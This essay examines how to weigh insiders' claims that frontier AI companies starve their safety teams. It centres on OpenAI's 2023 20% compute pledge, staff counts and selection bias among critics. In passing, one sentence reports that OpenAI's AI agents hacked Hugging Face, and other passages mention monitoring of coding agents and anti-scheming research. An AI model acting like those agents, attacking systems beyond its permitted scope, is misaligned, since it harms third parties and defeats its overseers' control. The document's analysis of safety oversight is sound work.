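# How to weigh insiders' claims that AI companies starve their safety teams

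## What insiders allege and why outsiders depend on them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. They sell access to their models and spend heavily on building stronger ones, and most also employ teams to keep the models from doing harm. Since 2023, current and former employees of some of these companies have said that the safety teams get too little of what they need. An insider who reports alleged wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a court, the press or the public is usually called a whistleblower.

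A company's safety resources are the staff, money, testing time and compute that its safety teams need. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Hardly anyone outside a company knows how large its safety resources are, so the public learns about them mostly from people who have worked there.

Safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly in a series of posts. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would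 soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Readers had very few figures they could use to check Coxon's accusations.

### What safety teams do and what they use

Some safety work concerns the product about to go on sale. Staff train a model on human ratings of its answers, build classifiers (programs that catch dangerous requests), and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Other work is longer-term. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how it reaches its answers, and some teams deliberately build misbehaving models to study the misbehaviour. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked companies to distinguish these two kinds of work when describing their teams. OpenAI combined them in one list that included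 dangerous-capability tests, interpretability and "anti-scheming".

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that some safety research needs large amounts of computing power, either for experiments beforehand or for better monitoring while a model is in use. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents by running a top-class reasoning model at maximum effort over each agent's full history. Each check uses computing power that could have gone to something else.

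Testing delays a release because testers need a model close to its final form. Each week they spend on it is a week in which the company earns nothing from it and a rival may release first. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before a release, on a scale from under one week to over five. Two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks". OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use within the company.

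The conflict is easiest to see with chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a company might divide its compute among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. A chip assigned to one use is unavailable to the other two. In a share-sale filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded supply. If every team in a company is short of chips, a safety researcher who complains of not getting them may be describing a general shortage. Supporting the stronger charge, that the company starves safety in particular, requires comparing what safety and other teams received.

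### Why the amounts stay out of sight

Outsiders have trouble establishing even the size of a company's safety team, which should be easy to report. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on safety research teams, counting each person once. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and the published answers show nothing for Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. The institute wrote that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but without a survey answer, an outsider can't easily tell whether xAI has no such team or hasn't disclosed one. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic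 AI risk, which is a reason to rely more on its record of the companies' answers than on its grades.

Outsiders can at least estimate AI companies' total compute. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes estimates of how much computing power the largest developers rent or use. Share sales reveal a little more. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending in the documents for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong, which Epoch AI used for its estimates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, names the responsible development of advanced AI as the company's public benefit purpose. Gan calculates from the accounts in that filing that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more covers model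 development, internal use, free users and research, including an unknown amount for safety.

Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. According to Gan, that figure rests on best-effort labels covering a single week, and AI companies do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need. If so, an employee who quotes a company-wide percentage is probably passing on somebody's estimate.

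Published research is another place to look. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures safety's share of what the companies publish, though in a note at the top of the cross-posted version its author calls the link between that share and the thing of interest dubious. Companies can do safety work without publishing it, and a paper that needed three people and a laptop counts the same as one that needed thousands of chips.

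Even with full access to a company's books, outsiders would have to decide what to count, because safety work has no standard definition. Suppose a hypothetical company spends 2 percent of its compute on long-term safety research, 4 percent on classifiers and monitoring, and 6 percent on training its models with human ratings. Its safety share could be 2, 6 or 12 percent, depending on which of these count as safety work. Training on human ratings is the hardest to classify, because it makes a model better behaved but also more pleasant to use, which helps the company sell it. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety and capability work and that a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two, partly because the company knows so much more about the work.

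It proposes requiring companies to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code from any compute they count towards safety, and letting auditors inspect the records with the same access as a privileged employee. It also suggests that, if penalties are harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how much compute goes to outside customers. No such regime exists yet. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for independent auditors to assess their controls, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research. For now, most of the available data comes from the companies. More broadly, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data across the field. Employees also have a stake, through their shares, reputations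 and convictions.

### The forms that testimony takes

| Kind of testimony | What it can show | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation statement | What a named person with inside experience objects to, and when they left | Often short and general; a contract or a dispute may shape the wording |
| Press interview | Details, dates and answers to a reporter's questions | The reporter chooses what readers see |
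| Leaked document | What staff wrote for internal use, without expecting an outside audience | May be a draft, or one team's view |
| Anonymous quotation | Facts that an employee could not safely disclose by name | Readers cannot judge the speaker's position or motive |
| Group letter | How many employees will stand behind a common demand | The wording is a compromise, and many signers may lack first-hand knowledge |
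| Sworn testimony | Specific answers under penalty of perjury | Covers only what the questioners ask, often years later |

Real cases mix these forms. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly backed parts of the statement under their own names (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their agreement is stronger evidence than an anonymous colleague's would be, because anyone can look up what they do and both had a job to lose, but it supports only the points they endorsed.

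The same caution applies to numbers of signatures. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, by Nolan's count, signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. That many signatures is good evidence that concern about the pace is widespread among staff, but a request to slow development doesn't show what resources any company's safety team has.

### Four allegations that run together

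AI insiders make at least four separate allegations about their companies: too few resources for safety, skipped procedures, a bad culture and unacceptable danger. News stories often treat these as one complaint, roughly that the company doesn't take safety seriously. Each allegation needs different evidence, and only the first is directly about staff, compute, money and testing time.

An allegation that a safety team has too few resources is a claim about quantities, so payrolls, budgets and logs of chip use could in principle settle it. This is especially true when the company has named a figure in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of its compute to one safety effort.

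Whether a company skipped a safety procedure depends on what it was required or had promised to do, and when it did it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished after broad internal use had begun, but this is a breach only if some rule or promise required the testers to finish first. A skipped test may point to a staff shortage, because a team without enough people cannot run every test on time, but an executive may equally have overruled a well-staffed team.

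Complaints about culture concern what managers reward and whose objections count. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That complaint is mostly about culture, although his full sentence, reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), also mentions processes. Culture is the hardest of the four to check from outside because two honest colleagues can describe the same office differently. It is relevant to resources mainly as a possible explanation for a shortage, since a company that prizes launches will probably be slow to give up chips for anything else. Evidence of such a culture is a reason to look for a shortage but doesn't prove that there is one.

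The claim of unacceptable danger is about the technology and whether anyone should be building it at this speed. Most of Coxon's statement is of this kind, though it also criticizes culture. Nolan quotes the charge that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what its makers intend). Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. None of this implies that their teams are short of staff or chips, because a laboratory can generously fund research into a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

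A calculation by Gan shows that danger can remain high even after a large increase in safety resources. In Gan's model, which uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when safety research gets 5 percent of compute. Raising that share to 14.8 percent, at the expense of customers, lowers the chance to about 58 percent. The inputs are judgements, so the outputs are not forecasts. But if a company in that scenario truthfully announced that it had almost tripled its safety compute, a critic could still truthfully say that it was gambling with people's lives.

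How much safety work is enough depends partly on how dangerous the model is. A share of resources that is ample for a weak model may be far too small for a strong one, so two people who agree on every figure in the budget can still disagree about whether the company is starving its safety teams. When an insider says "too little", it helps to know what they think the resources have to achieve.

Anyone weighing such a claim can start by working out which of the four allegations the speaker is making and what total any percentage refers to. The next step is to consider who left, who stayed and who spoke, and then what the speaker was legally free to say, what they were in a position to know and what they lost by speaking. Leaked documents come after that, with Facebook as the test case, followed by anonymous quotations, which may all come from one person, and letters with many signatures. The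 same standards apply to the company's reply. The last steps are to compare the claim with the cases of NASA and Boeing, where official inquiries opened the records, find out how often claims of this kind have proved right, and combine the evidence into a judgement.

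## Establish exactly what is being claimed

Outsiders can check a complaint about safety resources only if they know which resource it concerns, who was supposed to get it, how much they got, what total any share refers to, and what period it covers. Most complaints supply two or three of these. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that over the past few months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). He named a resource, a recipient and a rough period, but no amount or total, so a percentage could not have proved or refuted his complaint.

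Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check a more specific version of Leike's complaint, such as "From November 2023 to May 2024, OpenAI gave Leike's team less than 5 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023." Leike didn't say this. Anyone who makes a complaint more specific has to keep track of which parts came from the witness and which they added.

People often repeat a percentage without saying what total it refers to, as they did with OpenAI's best-known promise about safety resources.

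### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

Leike explained "secured to date" in two interviews that summer, with Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* and with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. It meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had already ordered. The denominator was therefore a fixed amount that excluded anything OpenAI ordered later. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it got more compute. Leike said it depended on how things went, and the team might need less or might have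 to go back and ask for more.

Wiblin passed on a listener's worry that a fifth of the 2023 total could end up small compared with later totals. Leike didn't dispute the arithmetic, but said the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that it was a lot more than a threefold increase.

So OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had already secured, not a fifth of all its future compute. Its sentence was easy to misread because "over the next four years" comes right after "secured to date". The South China Morning Post wrote that the company was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include everything OpenAI would buy by 2027. Even Wiblin, who asked the careful question, introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give over 20 percent of its computational resources.

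The compute also may not have been promised to the Superalignment team itself. In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the new team and then dedicated the compute "to this effort", so many readers took the compute to be the team's. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team that was good at scaling things up might end up using a lot of it. This weakens the common charge that OpenAI broke the pledge simply because the Superalignment team got less than 20 percent.

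The purpose was much clearer. OpenAI said the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike told Filan that the work of making current models behave, which OpenAI used to call practical alignment, had moved to many other teams and probably occupied more than a hundred people. The Superalignment team, with about 20 people, would work on problems that had not yet arisen. By this description, compute spent on making ChatGPT safer did not count towards the 20 percent.

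### Three schedules and one misreading

OpenAI gave a period of four years but no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of it in the fourth.

These readings can differ so much because "compute" can mean machines or the work that machines do. Suppose a firm with 100 vans dedicates 20 percent of its fleet to a charity over four years. The charity would probably expect 20 vans for the whole time. But the firm might count 20 percent of its fleet as 20 vans for one year, and treat lending five vans for four years as equivalent.

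The table below applies the readings to an invented company. One unit is a fixed batch of chips running for a year. The company has secured 100 units a year by July 2023, all of them running from the start, and it grows until it runs 300 a year. Each cell gives the units that go to superintelligence alignment, followed by their share of the company's total for that year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (runs 100) | Year 2 (runs 150) | Year 3 (runs 200) | Year 4 (runs 300) | Four-year total |
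|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (13.3%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (6.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (3.3%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 20 |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the last | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.5%) | 17 (5.7%) | 20 |
| Misreading: 20% of all compute each year | 20 (20%) | 30 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 150 |

In the fourth year, the 5 units that the company provides annually are 5 percent of the old total and 1.7 percent of the new one. An executive can say that the company is delivering the promised 5 percent a year, and a safety researcher can say that safety work gets less than 2 percent of the company's compute. Both are telling the truth, but if a journalist prints their statements side by side, they will seem to contradict each other.

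Whether OpenAI was behind on its pledge when it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, also depends on the reading. Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If they were right, and no other team was using much compute on the problem, OpenAI was behind on the first schedule in the table but could still have been on time under the other two. The pledge runs until July 2027, so as of December 2026 OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of it in the remaining months.

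The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run it a great deal, which would use most of the compute late. Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale, and told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to spend the compute wisely. Low use in the first year is therefore roughly what one would expect. But if the leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, as Kahn's sources said, then the team had uses for more compute than it was getting, and its unreadiness can't fully explain the low use.

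Delay also makes the promise easier to keep. In the invented company, 17 units are 17 percent of everything it runs in the first year but 5.7 percent in the fourth. Delay also leaves less time for the research. OpenAI wanted the problem solved by mid-2027, and experiments that start in the last year can't inform much of the work done before then.

### Where the ambiguity stops helping OpenAI

A company may fairly interpret its own promise modestly if it chose that interpretation at the time and acted on it. But according to one of Kahn's sources, there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. OpenAI reassesses its compute budgets every quarter, so somebody had to convert the pledge into a quarterly amount to keep it on any schedule. If nobody did, the company couldn't tell whether it was on track, and its later assurance that it was keeping the pledge is worth little. The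 claim about metrics comes from one anonymous source, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the schedule it used.

Leike had also told Filan that OpenAI chose 20 percent, rather than 5 or 80, because it was large enough to show the company was serious and small enough to leave it able to train leading models. A company that picks a number partly to show it is serious has a weak case for adopting the smallest interpretation of that number when questioned.

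In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the company planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators cited the 2023 announcement in a footnote but changed the promise in two ways. They left out "secured to date", which made the promise larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made it easier to meet.

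Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied within days that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", and that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". NDTV summarised this less carefully, as a promise to keep allocating "20% of its computing resources" to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman then posted a shorter version of the commitment on 1 August and presented it as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

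| Version | Share | Of what total | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
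| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for one team, and both the announcement and Leike's interviews support that. But "safety efforts happening across our company" naturally includes work on current products, which OpenAI had treated as separate in 2023, so Kwon was wrong to say "always". Altman's version has the same problem and also omits which compute the percentage applies to. Read literally, it is a much bigger promise than OpenAI ever made, for a much broader purpose.

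The change of purpose could matter more than any choice of schedule. Suppose the invented company was already using 12 of its 100 units to make its current products safe. A promise of 20 units a year for superintelligence alignment would raise its safety total to 32, while a promise of 20 for safety in general would require only 8 more. If it was already using 20, the second promise would require nothing new. Leike gave no compute figure for the hundred or more people who worked on current models in 2023, so outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI was to that case. But OpenAI presented the pledge as a large new investment, so it is hard to accept a reading under which it might have required nothing new.

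Critics got the wording wrong too. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a correction that users of the social network X wrote for Altman's post. They correctly wrote that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of compute secured to date, specifically for the superalignment effort. They added that the Superalignment team never received it, but the promise was for the effort, so the team's allotment does not settle whether OpenAI kept it.

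Press reports and company web pages introduced further versions. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which even 1% would satisfy. According to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a monitoring service's record of an OpenAI page, OpenAI still described itself in May 2026 as "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem, two years after it dissolved the team. If that copy is accurate, OpenAI was itself spreading the version that doesn't specify which compute the 20% is measured against.

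Another 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its expanded monitoring takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during some kinds of training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the monitoring as an additional 20 percent compute burden on aspects of training. Both descriptions apply the 20 percent to only part of OpenAI's compute, so neither means that a fifth of the total now goes to safety. If the invented company runs 300 units and monitors 60 of them, the monitoring takes 12 units, or 4 percent of the total. The estimate shares only its number with the 2023 pledge,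 and the 2023 announcement kept work like monitoring current models separate.

### Counting people

Claims about staff need the same treatment. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) correctly reported this loss as nearly half (14 of 30, or 47 percent). It also named ten researchers who had gone, including Sutskever and Leike. If all ten belonged to Kokotajlo's 30, readers can check most of the departures by name.

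The 47 percent depends on who is counted in the 30. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with keeping future AGI systems from causing catastrophe. If we add the hundred or so people Leike had described as working on current models, the same 14 departures are about 11 percent of 130. That figure is rough because Leike gave his estimate a year before Kokotajlo did, and it ignores anyone who left the larger group. Even so, a spokesperson could have said that most of OpenAI's safety staff were still there without contradicting Kokotajlo.

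His estimate also covered only how many of the original group remained, so it left out anyone hired since. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers in the meantime (an invented figure), it would have had 26, a drop of 13 percent, and Kokotajlo's statement would still have been accurate. To tell whether the company was shrinking this work, a reader needs the number of new hires as well as departures.

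Transfers also complicate the count. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it, according to Kahn, but OpenAI told them it was moving them to other teams. Kokotajlo himself told Goldman that some had gone to teams where they could do similar work. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI after learning at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving its AGI Readiness team. She later testified in court that members could look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Both accounts can be true, because some people may be able to continue their work after a reorganisation while others can't.

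The mission alignment team is a smaller case but in some ways a harder one. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and broke it up in early 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* adds that a spokesperson said the members were doing similar work in their new roles, but that OpenAI didn't disclose their assignments.

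It is unclear whether these seven people were safety staff, because two copies of TechCrunch's report on the closure open with different descriptions of the team. In the version Ftrain quotes, the team's job was to communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees. In the copy credited to Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, its focus was ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", a description that came from OpenAI. OpenAI lost no safety researchers by closing the team if the first description is right, and between zero and seven if the second is, depending on what the seven do now.

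There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, but not that it cut its safety staff by seven. The spokesperson's assurance doesn't show that the work continued at the same level either. If each of the seven now spent one day a week on their old work, OpenAI could say they were doing similar work, but their combined time would equal only 1.4 full-time jobs.

The same problem came up on a larger scale in August 2026, when OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that different teams would take over areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. To tell whether OpenAI now does less of this work, one would need to know how many people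 on those teams do it as their main job, and how many people did so before the change.

### Questions to put to a claim

These questions apply equally to an employee's complaint and a company's assurance.

- What exactly did the person say or write? Find the original sentence, with its date, before relying on anyone's summary, including a senator's or the company's own.
- Which resource is it about: staff, compute, money or testing time? A team can have enough of one and be short of another.
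- Who was supposed to get it: a named team, everyone working on a particular problem, or the whole company?
- Which work counts? Ask in particular whether the figure includes making current products safe, and whether the company was already doing that work when it made the promise.
- If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of? For compute, the total might be everything in use today, everything secured by some date, or only the part used for research or for one kind of task.
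- Is the amount a floor, a ceiling, an average or a target?
- Over what period, and on what schedule? Work out how much the company should have delivered by the date of the complaint, and whether the deadline has passed.
- For staff, how many people were doing the work before and after, counting new hires, transfers and part-time duties?
- What is the comparison: the team's own past, other teams in the company, a promise, or what the speaker thinks the danger requires?
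- Could the employee's statement and the company's both be true? If so, find the figure that would separate them, such as a quarterly allocation or a list of new assignments, and ask who has it.

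## Ask who left, who stayed and who spoke

By Kokotajlo's estimate, about 14 of the 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. Leike's and Kokotajlo's views of the company were widely reported, but few readers could name anyone who stayed or say whether they had enough chips. Selection bias is the error of treating the people one hears from as typical of everyone who could have spoken. It can make a contented team look unhappy or hide widespread discontent.

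### How a critic reaches the public

Before the public reads an insider's complaint, the insider has to join a company, become unhappy there, leave or risk the job, speak up, and interest a reporter. People drop out at every step, and they differ from those who go on to the next.

People who join safety teams usually worry about AI already. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving to Anthropic after leading a team at a grant-making foundation that investigated ideas summarized early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Recruits with that background probably want more safety work than the average employee, so more of them will find any given budget too small. But people who think the companies can't be trusted at all mostly don't apply, so the harshest critics are missing from the start.

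Recruits' unhappiness depends partly on what they expected. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge raised expectations, and a team with the same chips and no pledge might have complained less. People also become unhappy at work when they lose a responsibility, fall out with a manager or come to doubt the whole enterprise.

Leaving is easier for someone with savings and another offer than for someone whose visa depends on the job. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was going to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He had planned to write about the decision later, but Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more at once. One statement prompted the other, so two critical statements in one week don't show that conditions at Anthropic had suddenly got worse.

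Reporters then choose among the people who speak. A researcher who accuses a company of gambling with lives makes a better story than one who thanks the managers and leaves. Reporters also choose which sentences to quote, and can leave out the milder parts of a mixed statement.

### A team of 25

Suppose a safety team has 25 members, and that over a year 30 percent of the unhappy members and 2 percent of the content ones criticise the company in public, since even a content employee may have one serious complaint. If five members are unhappy, we should expect 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 critics among them and 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 among the rest, or 1.9 in total. If 20 are unhappy, we should expect 20 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 6.1.

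A reader who hears from only two critics may conclude that most of the team is unhappy when four-fifths of it is content. A single critic is even weaker evidence. At these rates, the chance that at least one person speaks out is about 89 percent with five unhappy members and over 99 percent with twenty. Four or more critics would be much better evidence, because the chance of that is about 10 percent with five unhappy members and 90 percent with twenty. These figures hold only if members decide separately whether to speak. If one resignation prompts others to speak, as Coxon's prompted Benton, a mostly contented team will produce four or more critics more than 10 percent of the time.

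The calculation also assumes that we know the team's size and how readily its members speak. The next table varies each in turn, keeping the rate at which contented members speak at 2 percent.

| Invented team | Members | Unhappy | Share of the unhappy who speak out | Expected critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly content | 25 | 5 | 30% | 1.9 |
| Mostly unhappy | 25 | 20 | 30% | 6.1 |
| Mostly content, outspoken | 25 | 5 | 90% | 4.9 |
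| Mostly unhappy, cautious | 25 | 20 | 10% | 2.1 |
| Mostly content, large | 100 | 20 | 30% | 7.6 |

The outspoken team has a quarter as many unhappy members as the cautious team but more than twice as many critics. The large team has the most critics, although four-fifths of its members are content.

This is a reason not to rank companies by how many public critics they have. Nolan noted that most such rebukes had targeted OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided them before Coxon's. Anthropic may have treated its safety staff better, but it may also have had fewer people leave, or staff with stronger reasons to keep quiet.

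Selection bias matters much more when we draw conclusions about the rest of the team than when we check a specific statement. If a critic says the company refused a request for chips in March, the records will show whether it did, however unusual the critic is. But "the safety team feels starved" is a claim about 25 people, and one witness can't establish it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to improve things (voice). Managers can tell from exit that something is wrong, but they also learn from voice what it is. The easier it is to leave, the less people complain. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, delays exit and gives members a reason to try voice first.

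Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the businesses that shipped cargo were the railways' most upset and potentially most vocal customers, and they had quickly switched to trucks. The managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the state subsidised the railways, and the customers who might have forced them to improve had gone. In an extract printed much later, Hirschman (1994) described voice as "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members leave.

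If safety teams work the same way, the people who care most about safety will leave first if they have somewhere good to go. Complaints inside the company will fall even though nothing has improved. The loss may hurt a company more than it hurt the railways, because the company competes for researchers, but it can also hire replacements who complain less.

Hirschman's account is less clear about loyal employees. A loyal customer complains to the shop, but a loyal employee may say nothing for fear that the boss will take a complaint for disloyalty. Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. Hirschman later acknowledged that in East Germany in 1989, the wave of people leaving helped prompt those who wanted to stay to protest. Something similar happened on a tiny scale at Anthropic, where Hubinger and Marks, who were staying, spoke publicly only after Coxon had left. So silence or a sudden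 burst of complaints is hard to interpret without knowing who has recently left.

### Why the people who stay may sound content

Employees who stay have their own reasons to keep quiet, and money is the easiest to study. A stock option lets an employee buy company shares at a fixed price, so it is worth more when the share price rises and may be worth nothing after a scandal. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies that misreported their finances gave ordinary staff more options while doing so. Among those companies, the ones that gave more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and the firms that no insider reported had granted 78 percent more options than the ones insiders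 exposed.

Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called its evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Firms that grant many stock options may differ from others in ways that also make whistleblowing rarer. Complaining about a shortage of chips is also different from reporting accounting fraud. Still, the sums at AI companies are unusually large. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Current and former employees who own shares have an obvious reason not to alarm investors.

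Fear of dismissal works in the same direction, and conviction may matter as much as either. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described working at Anthropic among intelligent, well-intentioned people who shared many of the same biases. Zarkesh reported not seeing the extent of their own motivated reasoning until after leaving. But Zarkesh then spent about three months in hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media. People who leave find new peers with opinions of their own, and having given up a good job, they also have a motive to believe they were right to go.

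Employees who stay don't necessarily approve, either. Coxon told *Time* that colleagues had an "atmosphere of almost resignation" about the race between companies, and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. A reporter who asked them about resources might hear no complaint, because they had stopped expecting anything better.

Some of the people who now speak for a safety team arrived after the critics left. When OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, its members included the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. Of these five technical leaders, only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in those or similar roles eleven months later, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A successor can honestly say that the team has what it needs without knowing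 what it had two years earlier.

### Staff who defended their company

Testimony from safety staff who think they have enough resources would be a useful check on the critics. Hubinger offered a partial defence of Anthropic, writing that it "is trying its best" (quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan yet, which makes the defence more believable. But trying hard doesn't show that a safety team has enough chips.

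Leike addressed the question more directly in the summer of 2023, when he presented the pledge as a large increase on earlier alignment spending. His May 2024 complaint is consistent with that, because it concerned what the company had delivered rather than what it had promised. Anyone who had asked only serving staff in 2023 would have been reassured.

A contented safety team also gets less coverage than an unhappy one. A team getting the chips it asked for isn't news, and an employee who says it did sounds like a company spokesperson. Finding few such statements is therefore weak evidence that few people would make them.

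### Leavers who were mild, mixed or silent

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to work on issues across the industry, publish more freely and be less biased. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes", and thought most people who could work there should do so.

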